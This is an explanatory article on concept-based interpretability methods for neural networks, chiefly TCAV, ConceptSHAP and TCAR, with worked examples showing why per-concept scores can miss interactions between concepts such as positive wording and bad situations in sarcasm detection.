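# Explaining models by combinations of concepts

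## How a single concept is found and scored

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It describes a network's behaviour in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and recognise in inputs, such as "striped" in a photograph or "positive wording" in a sentence. The best-known methods give each concept one score for each class that the network can predict. This works less well when behaviour depends on how concepts combine. For example, "Lovely, the train is cancelled again" is sarcastic because it describes a bad situation in positive words, and neither property alone would make it sarcastic. Methods for describing such combinations build on the techniques used for single concepts, many of which go back to a 2017 method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

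### Activations, layers and logits

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. The numbers a layer computes for one input are its activations. They can serve as coordinates, so a layer with 512 activations places every input at a point in a 512-dimensional space.

For each class, the network finally computes a number called a logit, which can take any value. A last formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. TCAV works with the logit, which helps because a probability close to 1 hardly changes even when its logit keeps rising.

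None of the 512 numbers is labelled "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed that the user define a concept by examples and represent it by a direction in the space of activations. The concept can be anything for which the user can collect recognisable examples, even if it was not a class or label in the network's training. The method leaves the network unchanged.

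### TCAV step by step

The user first collects inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and random photographs as counterexamples. Such a collection is called a probe dataset. The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search engine.

Next the user fits a linear classifier, which separates the two sets of points with a flat boundary. The concept vector v, called a concept activation vector (CAV) in the literature, has length 1 and points at right angles to the boundary, toward the striped side. As a first check, the user measures the classifier's accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. If it is no better than chance, the vector is not worth using. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer of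 their network, while objects became easier to separate in the later layers.

So far nothing connects v to the prediction. A network can carry information about stripes and make no use of it. To test for use, the user takes one zebra photograph and computes the gradient of the zebra logit at the chosen layer: a list that gives, for each activation, how fast the logit would rise if that activation alone rose. Multiplying the gradient and v entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product) yields the sensitivity:

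S = (gradient of the class logit) · v

S is the rate at which the logit changes as the photograph's activations move a very small step along v. The user computes S for every photograph of the class. The TCAV score is the share of these photographs for which S is above 0.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept vector for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four zebra photographs.

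| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S | Above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.00 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.7) | 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.00 | yes |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.50 | no |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score is the fraction of photographs for which a step towards stripes would raise the logit. The size of the increase doesn't affect it, so photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is fifty times smaller.

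### Ruling out chance

Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, will yield a vector. A vector fitted to random sets is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the scores of many such vectors average about 0.5, though a single one can score far from that. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each concept vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They kept the concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test, so they discarded it.

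Later users often compare a concept's scores with measured chance scores instead of the theoretical 0.5. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes such a procedure for networks that recognise skin cancer. It uses 20 runs per concept, and another 20 in which one fixed random set replaces the concept and is compared with other random sets. A t-test compares the two groups, with a correction for testing seven concepts. The reported effect is the concept's mean score minus the mean score of the random runs. This subtraction is sensible because chance scores may not centre exactly on 0.5 when one random set is held fixed.

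Passing the test shows that a score is not noise, but not that it tracks what the network relies on. To check that, Kim and colleagues built a case in which they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that kept its accuracy must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed that accuracy closely for both classes they reported, cabs and cucumbers. When 50 people judged the same question from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This is decent evidence that TCAV can rank two rival concepts, but the experiment did not test the case in which a network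 needs both.

### A text case

The method can be applied to language with little change. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, applies it to a small network that sorts film reviews by sentiment. The examples for the concept "positive adjectives" are seven-token snippets in which a word or phrase such as "so good" or "fantastic" is surrounded by full stops and padding. Its position varies so that the vector does not depend on it. Five random sets of snippets from old poems serve as counterexamples. The list of positive adjectives, partly picked by hand, also contains "antic" and "grotesque", which suggests that concept examples need careful checking.

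The tutorial then scores three positive sentences and three negative ones, including "It was not a good movie", at two layers. For the positive sentences, "positive adjectives" scores high with all five random sets, and a t-test separates it from the neutral concept at the 0.05 level. For the negative sentences, it scores low. With three sentences, a single run can only produce 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so this is only a demonstration. The network has just one output, so the contrast means that a step along the same vector raised that output more often for the positive sentences than for the negative ones. The concept's effect depended on what else was in the sentence.

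### How repeatable the scores are, and what they cost

Much of the work on TCAV since 2017 has focused on its reliability. Angus Nicolson and colleagues showed in *Explaining Explainability* (2025) that concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers and can be entangled, meaning they overlap with the vectors of other concepts. The classifier used to fit a concept vector looks for the direction that best separates two sets of examples. Frederik Pahde and colleagues found in *Navigating Neural Space* (2025) that signals unrelated to the concept can tilt this direction away from the concept. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the counterexamples from those of the concept examples.

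The score also depends on which random photographs are used. In the zebra example, suppose a second run with other random photographs gives v = (0.55, 0.835), a barely different arrow. The sensitivity of photograph 2 falls from 0.04 to about −0.03, and the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the sensitivities shrinks too, but that of the TCAV score may not, because an input whose true sensitivity is about zero keeps switching between positive and negative however small the errors become. In experiments on images, census records and film reviews, the variance of the score levelled off as N grew. Averaging the scores of s separate runs reduces that variance roughly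 as 1/s. For a fixed number of random examples, they therefore recommend several modest runs to get a steady score, or one large run to get a steady vector.

Two papers from May 2026 change the procedure. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with a graded one. It divides each sensitivity by its standard error and passes the result through the bell curve's cumulative function, so that a clearly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1, a clearly negative one as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about ½. If every standard error in the zebra example is 0.1, the two runs score 0.66 and 0.59, compared with 0.75 and 0.50 under plain TCAV. With this scaling, each vote can be read as the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A flatter version of the curve gives a score with the same expected value as averaged TCAV. For a neutral concept, the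 variance of that score is about one third lower than that of averaged TCAV with the same number of examples.

That figure assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. In tests on bird photographs, the flatter version had the lowest variance of the methods compared, and the ranking of concepts hardly changed. Schnoor and colleagues conclude that the user should put all examples into a single vector. The earlier advice to split them can also be right, because splitting helps when the votes are all-or-nothing but not when they are graded. Neither approach corrects a vector that points in the wrong direction. In the bird data, for example, a vector for an attribute could partly reflect which species have that attribute.

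The other complaint is that the method takes a lot of computation. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the fitting of the vector by a factor of about 46 on average, using a method based on means, but a gradient must still be computed for every input. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by moving to the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. In many image classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant. The gradient is then the same list of weights for every input, so S is also the same for every input and can be computed with a single dot product. As a result, the TCAV score at such a layer is always exactly 0 or 1, and no concept's sensitivity there can depend on which other concepts are present.

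E-TCAV uses this quickly computed score as a stand-in for the scores at nearby earlier layers. Aslam and colleagues measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the two layers' scores, and found it mostly above 0.75 up to four layers back. Run time fell by 13 to 32%. But for one network on face photographs, agreement with the layer immediately before was only 0.20, and for another on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it fell to 0.35 four layers back. On a language model that flags toxic comments, agreement was perfect when they computed concept vectors from averages, but between 0.44 and 0.70 when they used the usual classifier. It would be wise to compute the full scores for a few concepts before using the shortcut on a new network.

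### Other terms

TCAV finds concepts in a trained network from a user's examples. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to predict a set of named concepts from the input and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. Its designers have to choose the concepts before training.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, starts without any concepts. It is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from only a few directions at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature, and people name it afterwards, if they can, by looking at the inputs that activate it.

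An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or to activations, made to see how the output responds. Examples include swapping "lovely" for "dreadful" in a sentence and adding a concept vector to a layer's activations. Sensitivity predicts the effect of a very small intervention, but the effect of a larger one can differ from that prediction because the logit may not keep changing at the same rate.

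Two concepts interact when the effect of one on the output depends on whether the other is present. For example, positive wording and bad situations interact if positive wording raises a sarcasm detector's output only in sentences about bad situations. If each concept instead adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is present, the response is additive.

Logical operators give exact names to some of these patterns. For two concepts A and B, with 1 for present or true and 0 for absent or false:

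| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND requires both concepts, OR requires at least one, and XOR ("exclusive or") requires exactly one. NOT applies to a single concept and reverses it, so "striped AND NOT hoofed" fits a tiger but not a zebra.

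## What separate concept scores leave out

A sarcasm detector could work like AND and flag a sentence only if it describes a bad situation in positive words. It could also work like OR and flag any sentence that describes a bad situation or uses positive words, including plain complaints and sincere praise. Separate concept scores give each concept a number but give none to combinations, so they can be the same for both detectors.

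### Sarcasm as a contrast

Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013), in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, studied a form of sarcasm common on Twitter that pairs a positive phrase with a bad situation, as in "Oh how I love being ignored." Their program learned lists of both from 175,000 tweets, a fifth of which had a hashtag such as #sarcasm. It started from the word "love" and collected situations that tended to follow it in the tagged tweets. Then it collected positive phrases that tended to come before those situations, and repeated the two steps until it found nothing new. The lists included 26 positive verb phrases, such as "can't wait", and 239 situations, such as "being sick".

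They tried the lists on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled by hand, 23% of them as sarcastic.

| Tweets containing | Share that were sarcastic |
|---|---|
| a positive verb phrase | 45% |
| a negative situation | 38% |
| both, in any order | 56% |
| a positive verb phrase, then a negative situation at most five words away | 70% |

The strictest rule caught only 9% of the sarcastic tweets. Openly negative words did not work well in place of bad situations. When a positive word came shortly before a negative one, at most 40% of the tweets were sarcastic.

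The combination is a better sign of sarcasm than either part, but that doesn't show that a detector has to treat it as a combination. A positive verb phrase multiplies the odds of sarcasm by about 2.7, and a negative situation by about 2.0. Applying both factors to the overall odds predicts that about 63% of tweets with both features would be sarcastic, which lies between the two measured figures. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logits, so a detector that adds up the evidence might do reasonably well. A network trained on such tweets could have learned either to add up the evidence or to detect the combination.

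Some sarcasm doesn't fit this pattern. Riloff and colleagues call it just one type and mention a rarer one that reverses the contrast, using negative words about something good. Other cases depend on the conversation. With the hashtags hidden, annotators judged only 45% of the tagged tweets to be sarcastic. *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists ten kinds of cue, including punctuation, emotional contrasts and cultural background.

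In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, Yi, Xia and Long (2025) used six collections of ironic text, including one of rhetorical questions and one of exaggerations. A detector built on the language model BERT scored 0.78 when trained and tested on the same Twitter collection, but between 0.39 and 0.61 when either the training or the test data came from another collection. Differences between platforms and annotators may explain part of that drop. Still, a detector that handles the contrast well may miss much other sarcasm.

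### Two classifiers with the same scores

Let p stand for how positive the wording of a sentence is, and n for how bad the situation is, both between 0 and 1. Here are two invented sarcasm detectors that compute their logit from p and n:

conjunctive classifier: −2 + 0.5p + 0.5n + 4pn

additive classifier: −2 + 2.5p + 2.5n

| Sentence | p | n | Conjunctive logit | Additive logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
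| "The train is here" | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| "Lovely, the train is early" | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "The train is cancelled again" | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| "Lovely, the train is cancelled again" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A logit above 0 means a probability above one half, so the conjunctive classifier flags only the last sentence and the additive classifier flags the last three. They agree about the last sentence, which has both concepts, but for different reasons. If the writer replaced "lovely" with a neutral word, only the additive classifier would still flag the sentence.

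To apply TCAV, suppose that p and n are the only two activations of the chosen layer. The concept vectors are then (1, 0) for positive wording and (0, 1) for a bad situation. The sensitivity to positive wording is the rate at which the logit rises with p:

conjunctive classifier: 0.5 + 4n

additive classifier: 2.5

The sensitivity to a bad situation follows the same formulas with p in place of n. All these sensitivities are positive for every sentence, so each concept has a TCAV score of 1.0 in each classifier.

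Kim and colleagues point out that a user could count the size of the sensitivities as well as their sign. In this example, if the four sentences are equally common, the two classifiers would still have the same mean sensitivity to positive wording, 2.5. The conjunctive classifier's sensitivity is 0.5 for two of the sentences and 4.5 for the other two, while the additive classifier's is 2.5 for all four.

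The means differ, at 4.5 and 2.5, if the user includes only sentences that have both concepts. But a mean of 4.5 does not prove that the concepts interact, because a third classifier that is additive, with the logit −6 + 4.5p + 4.5n, would have the same sensitivity and the same logit of 3 for those sentences.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier concept-based methods for considering concepts one at a time. Such methods cannot show whether it takes several concepts together to change an output or to keep it the same.

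### Shapley values and ConceptSHAP

The Shapley value, from game theory, looks more promising because it accounts for combinations. It divides a total among contributors by giving each the average amount it adds across every possible order of joining. SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions, uses Shapley values to divide a model's output among its input features.

A sentence with both concepts can be built from a sentence with neither by adding the concepts in either order. In the conjunctive classifier, positive wording adds 0.5 to the logit if it is added first and 4.5 if the bad situation is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. In the additive classifier, it adds 2.5 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 2.5. The same calculation gives the bad situation 2.5 in both classifiers. The two classifiers therefore have the same Shapley values, which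 add up to 5, the increase in the logit from −2 with neither concept to 3 with both.

The Shapley calculation takes the combination of concepts into account, but the separate scores don't show it. In the conjunctive classifier, 4 of the 5 points appear only when both concepts are present, and the Shapley value assigns 2 of these to each concept. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that, for input features in general, two features with similar scores can play entirely different roles, because methods of this kind divide an interaction among the features involved. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that users may then conclude that the model judges each feature independently.

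ConceptSHAP applies the same idea to concepts, but it divides up something other than the logit. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, first define the completeness of a set of concepts, which measures how much of the network's performance survives if only the concepts' values are known:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the network − chance accuracy)

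To find the accuracy from the concepts alone, they train a small network to turn the concepts' values back into activations of the chosen layer, and let the rest of the original network finish the prediction. The ConceptSHAP score of concept i among m concepts is then

s(i) = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)]

where η is completeness, S runs over all sets of the other concepts, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. With two concepts, this is the average of what a concept adds on its own and what it adds to the other one.

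To apply ConceptSHAP to the two sarcasm detectors, suppose the four kinds of sentence are equally common and each detector's own answers count as correct. For the conjunctive classifier, always answering "not sarcastic" would be right 75% of the time. Using this as the chance accuracy gives an empty set of concepts a completeness of 0. Knowing only p or only n still gives 75% accuracy, but knowing both gives 100%. Completeness is therefore 0 for each concept alone and 1 for the pair, so each concept gets a ConceptSHAP score of 0.5. For the additive classifier, the best constant answer is "sarcastic", and all the numbers are the same.

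XOR also gives 0.5 for each concept, although its chance accuracy is 50%. Yeh and colleagues use XOR to show why completeness is needed. If the output is the XOR of many concepts, a person who knows all but one of them can still only guess the output, and TCAV may fail to find the concepts. ConceptSHAP has the advantage of crediting them, but it cannot distinguish AND, OR and XOR, because it gives interchangeable concepts equal shares and the shares always add up to the completeness of the whole set.

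A concept with a higher score can also have a weaker effect on the output. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews, with a completeness of 0.97. In the passages closest to one concept, the most frequent words included "worst" and "awful", while for another the most frequent word was "not". Appending such passages to reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103 for the "worst" concept, but only to 0.364 for the "not" concept. Yet the "not" concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps to recover the predictions for mildly negative reviews. The effect of "not" also depends on the words around it, which a single score cannot show.

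### A concept that helps and hurts

In both sarcasm detectors, positive wording at least looked important. That is not guaranteed. Consider an invented sentiment model whose output is positive for praise and negative for criticism:

p − n − 2pn

Positive wording about a good situation gives 1, and neutral wording about a bad situation gives −1. Positive wording about a bad situation gives −2, because the model scores it as a biting complaint. The sensitivity to positive wording is 1 − 2n, which is +1 in good situations and −1 in bad ones.

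If half of the sentences describe good situations and half describe bad ones, the TCAV score for positive wording is 0.5 and the mean sensitivity is 0. The Shapley value for a sentence with both concepts is also 0, because positive wording contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second. By all three measures, the model appears to ignore positive wording, although it responds to it in every sentence.

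The usual significance test would not catch the mistake, because it treats scores around 0.5 as chance. Reporting the spread of the scores wouldn't necessarily help. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), which uses TCAV to examine how a toxic-language classifier treats sentiment, reports the mean and standard deviation of the scores over many refitted concept vectors. In the sentiment example, refitting the vector would hardly change the score, so the mean would be about 0.5 with almost no spread. This standard deviation doesn't measure the disagreement between sentences.

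The score also changes with the collection of sentences. For the same model, it would be 0.8 with 80% good situations and 0.2 with 20%. ConceptSHAP does better because it shows that positive wording is relevant. If outputs above 0 count as positive, a person needs both p and n to improve on a constant guess, so each concept gets 0.5. But these scores don't show that positive wording helps in some sentences and hurts in others.

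Counting signs can also make an irrelevant concept look important. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green at random, so colour was irrelevant to the task, and the network classified every test image correctly. Colour still had a significant TCAV score in two of three layers, because its small sensitivities mostly had the same sign and TCAV counts small sensitivities as much as large ones.

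### Why adding concept vectors does not help

An obvious idea is to add the vectors for positive wording and a bad situation, and score the result as a combined concept. Call the vectors v1 and v2, and let g be the gradient of the logit at one input. For any numbers a and b, the sensitivity to the combined vector is

g · (a·v1 + b·v2) = a(g · v1) + b(g · v2) = a·S1 + b·S2

where S1 and S2 are the separate sensitivities. This holds in any network and for any two vectors, whether or not they overlap. Scaling the combined vector to length 1 only divides the result by a positive number. The TCAV score of the combined vector can differ from both separate scores, but the user could have worked it out from S1 and S2 without going back to the network.

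For the sentence with both concepts, the conjunctive classifier has a sensitivity of 9 to v1 + v2, which is the sum of its sensitivities to each (4.5 + 4.5). An additive classifier with weights of 4.5 would give the same result. A gradient approximates the logit as linear near one point, so the effects of two steps always add up. Yeh and colleagues make the same objection when they write that the TCAV score assumes a first-order relationship between concepts and outputs. The interaction appears as a change in slope, with the sensitivity to p rising from 0.5 to 4.5 as n goes from 0 to 1. To see it, the user has to compare at least two points or take a step large enough for the slope to change along the way.

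Kim and colleagues put two concepts into one vector by training a classifier to separate examples of one concept from examples of the other, such as striped and dotted textures, instead of from random pictures. This relative concept vector is useful for comparing similar concepts. But if the user computes all the vectors from average activations with the same random pictures, the relative vector is v1 − v2 before scaling, and the sensitivity to it is S1 − S2 up to that scaling.

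### Giving the combination a concept of its own

The user could also treat "sarcasm" as a concept, with sarcastic sentences as examples and other sentences as counterexamples. This helps very little in the two-activation layer. The sarcastic sentence is at (1, 1) and the other three average (⅓, ⅓), so the difference points along (1, 1), the sum of the two concept vectors. The TCAV score is again 1.0 for both classifiers.

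A later layer of a real network might have a separate direction for sarcasm that becomes active only when both properties are present. A user could then find it with a concept vector, and a high score would be good evidence that sarcasm matters to the output. The score would not show how the network got from wording and situation to sarcasm, or whether it used those properties at all. The user also has to think of the combination beforehand. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, most of which have no name.

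A vector may also be too simple a description of a concept. For example, a layer could place tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, and lions and cows at the other two. No flat boundary would then separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) therefore replaces the flat boundary with a curved one, based on how close an input's activations are to those of known examples. The concept's region can consist of several separate clusters, and the TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside it.

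TCAR scores had a correlation of 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds with the true share of each class's inputs that showed a concept. The correlations for TCAV were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. This is strong evidence that TCAR's regions locate concepts well. But as a comparison of explanations, the test favours TCAR because TCAR estimates that share directly, while TCAV measures how the model's output responds to a concept.

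This difference is a drawback for combinations. TCAR uses no gradient of the output, so nothing after the chosen layer affects its scores. The conjunctive and additive classifiers have the same activations p and n, so they would get the same TCAR scores on any collection of sentences, as would a classifier using any other formula in p and n. An appendix extends the method to the overlap between two concepts' regions, but overlap shows which concepts tend to occur together, not whether the model needs both.

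A combination that has its own name can be tested as a single concept, as Crabbé and van der Schaar did with prostate cancer grades. They trained a network to predict deaths from the disease using records of 171,942 men. Doctors assign each patient a grade from 1 to 5 based on two numbers, the Gleason scores. The network received the scores but not the grade. Classifiers fitted to its activations still identified each grade with 90 to 100% accuracy, and higher grades were associated with higher mortality. The activations therefore contained the information that distinguishes the grades, but the result does not show how the network combined the two scores. The researchers could look for the grades only because medicine had already defined them.

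### Looking at single inputs

Sensitivities at single inputs do contain some information about the interaction. In the conjunctive classifier, the sensitivity to positive wording is 0.5 for "Lovely, the train is early" and 4.5 for "Lovely, the train is cancelled again". This information is lost only when the user combines these numbers into one score for the class. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) criticizes TCAV and ConceptSHAP more generally for explaining a model at the level of classes and neglecting what is particular to each input.

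Schrouff and colleagues proposed integrated conceptual sensitivity, which compares an input with a baseline, such as the same activations with some of the concept removed, and adds up the sensitivity along the way from one to the other. For that baseline, the score equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It therefore avoids a weakness of plain sensitivity, which can be large even when the concept would only raise a probability from 0.9 to 0.92. On the bar images, colour no longer looked significant under the new score.

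Removing all positive wording lowers the conjunctive classifier's logit by 4.5 in the sarcastic sentence and by 0.5 in the sincere one. Schrouff and colleagues average these values to get an overall score. If the two sentences are equally common, the average is 2.5, the same as for the additive classifier. To keep the difference, a user would have to group the values by whether the other concept is present instead of averaging them.

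### When separate scores are enough

Separate concept scores leave nothing out if a model is additive in the concepts, because each concept then has a fixed effect that doesn't depend on the others. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes concept bottleneck models of this kind. Their score for a class is a weighted sum of the predicted concept values, so the weights fully describe the last step. For one image, a concept's contribution is its weight times its value. A faint "striped" with a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3 contributes 0.6, while an obvious "four legs" with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.09.

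Whether the effects of separate concepts add up can depend on whether the output is measured as a logit or a probability. In the additive classifier, positive wording always adds 2.5 to the logit, but it raises the probability of sarcasm by about 50 percentage points in a good situation (from 12% to 62%) and by about 33 in a bad one (from 62% to 95%).

Separate scores can also be enough for a model that isn't additive, if the question is narrow enough. A TCAV score of 1.0 for positive wording shows that a small step towards it would raise the logit for every sentence tested. Separate scores can also be enough when some combinations of concepts never occur in practice. If positive wording never appeared with a bad situation, fixed effects of 0.5 per concept would describe the conjunctive classifier exactly. The mean sensitivity would still be misleading, because at "The train is cancelled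 again" it measures a step towards a kind of sentence the classifier would never receive.

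## What the user has to supply: concepts, examples and labels

To tell the conjunctive sarcasm detector from the additive one, a user has to compare a detector's outputs for sentences with both concepts, with only one and with neither. This takes more preparation than a TCAV score. The user has to:

1. name the concepts that might matter
2. collect examples and counterexamples of each
3. choose one or more layers of the network
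4. check, on examples held back from the fitting, that each concept is recognisable from those layers
5. collect examples of every combination that the test will cover

Methods that describe single neurons also need masks showing where each concept appears in an image, and concept bottleneck models need concept labels for their training data.

### How many concepts

A list of k concepts contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair needs four groups of examples: both concepts, only the first, only the second and neither. Because each concept can be present or absent, the whole list has 2^k possible combinations.

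| Concepts | Pairs | Groups for all pairs | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 112 | 256 |
| 20 | 190 | 760 | about 1 million |
| 32 | 496 | 1,984 | about 4.3 billion |

An image labeled for 32 concepts can serve all 496 pairs of those concepts, because it belongs to one group for each pair. But someone has to supply the 32 labels for every image. Testing only the pairs that the user has a reason to suspect, such as positive wording and bad situations, takes much less work.

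People also have trouble with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied this with 125 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The explanations were for a network that names the scene in a photograph, and scored each class by a weighted sum of the concepts present. Participants saw ten photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked the concepts they could see, which updated the scores of four classes, and then predicted which of the four the network had chosen. Another group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

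| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The participants then saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the network's predictions, and chose the length they preferred. Of them, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but the evidence for that exact number is weak. Predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, nobody did the first task with more than 32, and most people preferred 16 or fewer.

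The drop in recognition matters more for combinations. If people notice each concept independently, they notice both members of a pair about 51% of the time with 8 concepts on the list, but only 32% of the time with 32. The explanations in the study also had no numbers for pairs. Adding a number for each pair would give even a list of 8 concepts 36 numbers.

### Concepts that are harder than the answer

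Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this because many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect the concepts from an image network's activations, then compared their performance with the scene network's performance on its own classes, using a measure of precision that adjusts for how common each label is.

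The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation scored from 9.6% ("screen door") to 39.9% ("toilet").

The comparison favours the scenes, because the scene network learned them through all its layers, while each concept had only a linear classifier on activations learned for another task. Even so, a concept that a linear classifier can't recognise has no usable concept vector. This could easily happen with sarcasm, where a word list covers much of the positive wording, but recognising a bad situation takes some knowledge of what people dislike.

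### Examples and counterexamples

The choice of probe dataset can change an explanation completely. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene network with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For cornfields, "dog" was a top concept only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the images, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

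Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts in each collection and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, although most of the vectors detected their concepts well within their own collection. High accuracy on held-out images therefore doesn't show that another collection would yield a similar vector. They suggest using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but few image collections have concept labels.

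The choice of counterexamples also affects the concept vectors. Nicolson and colleagues, in *Explaining Explainability*, fitted vectors for twelve clinical concepts in a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. Held-out accuracy was 50 to 65% with random images as counterexamples, where 50% is chance, and 60 to 75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. But with the expert-marked images, concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, often had the most similar vectors, probably because they had the same counterexamples.

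Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. When an explanation matches expert opinion, users can easily accept it without checking the vectors behind it.

For text, it also matters who assigns the labels. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) trained detectors on four sarcasm datasets. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the detectors did better with labels from other readers than with labels from the people who wrote the text. A user who labels text for "bad situation" also has to choose whether to label what the writer meant or what a reader would think.

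### Entangled concepts

Examples of one concept can also contain another concept more often than the counterexamples do. Suppose a user takes examples of positive wording from sarcastic tweets, so that 85% of them also describe a bad situation, compared with 10% of the counterexamples. In the layer with the two activations p and n, the average for the examples minus the average for the counterexamples is (1, 0.75). Scaled to length 1, this gives the concept vector (0.8, 0.6).

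A detector with the logit −2 + 4n ignores wording. Its gradient is (0, 4) for every sentence, so its sensitivity to this vector is 2.4, and "positive wording" still gets a TCAV score of 1.0. If bad situations were equally common among the examples and the counterexamples, the vector would be (1, 0) and the sensitivity would be 0.

This is entanglement: the score for one concept partly reflects another. Nicolson and colleagues studied it with Elements, a collection of computer-generated images whose objects vary in colour, shape, texture and a few other properties. They trained networks on three versions:

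- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles could be red.
- In the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together.

The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two vectors fitted to the same concept. The vectors for colours that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so a step towards "red" was also a step away from "blue" and "green".

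They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first version, only these two concepts had high scores in several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues thought the network was unlikely to have used colour, and attributed the high scores for "red" to entanglement.

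That is plausible, but a network could also treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and still classify those images correctly. Testing the network on striped red squares, which never appeared in its training data, would check this more directly.

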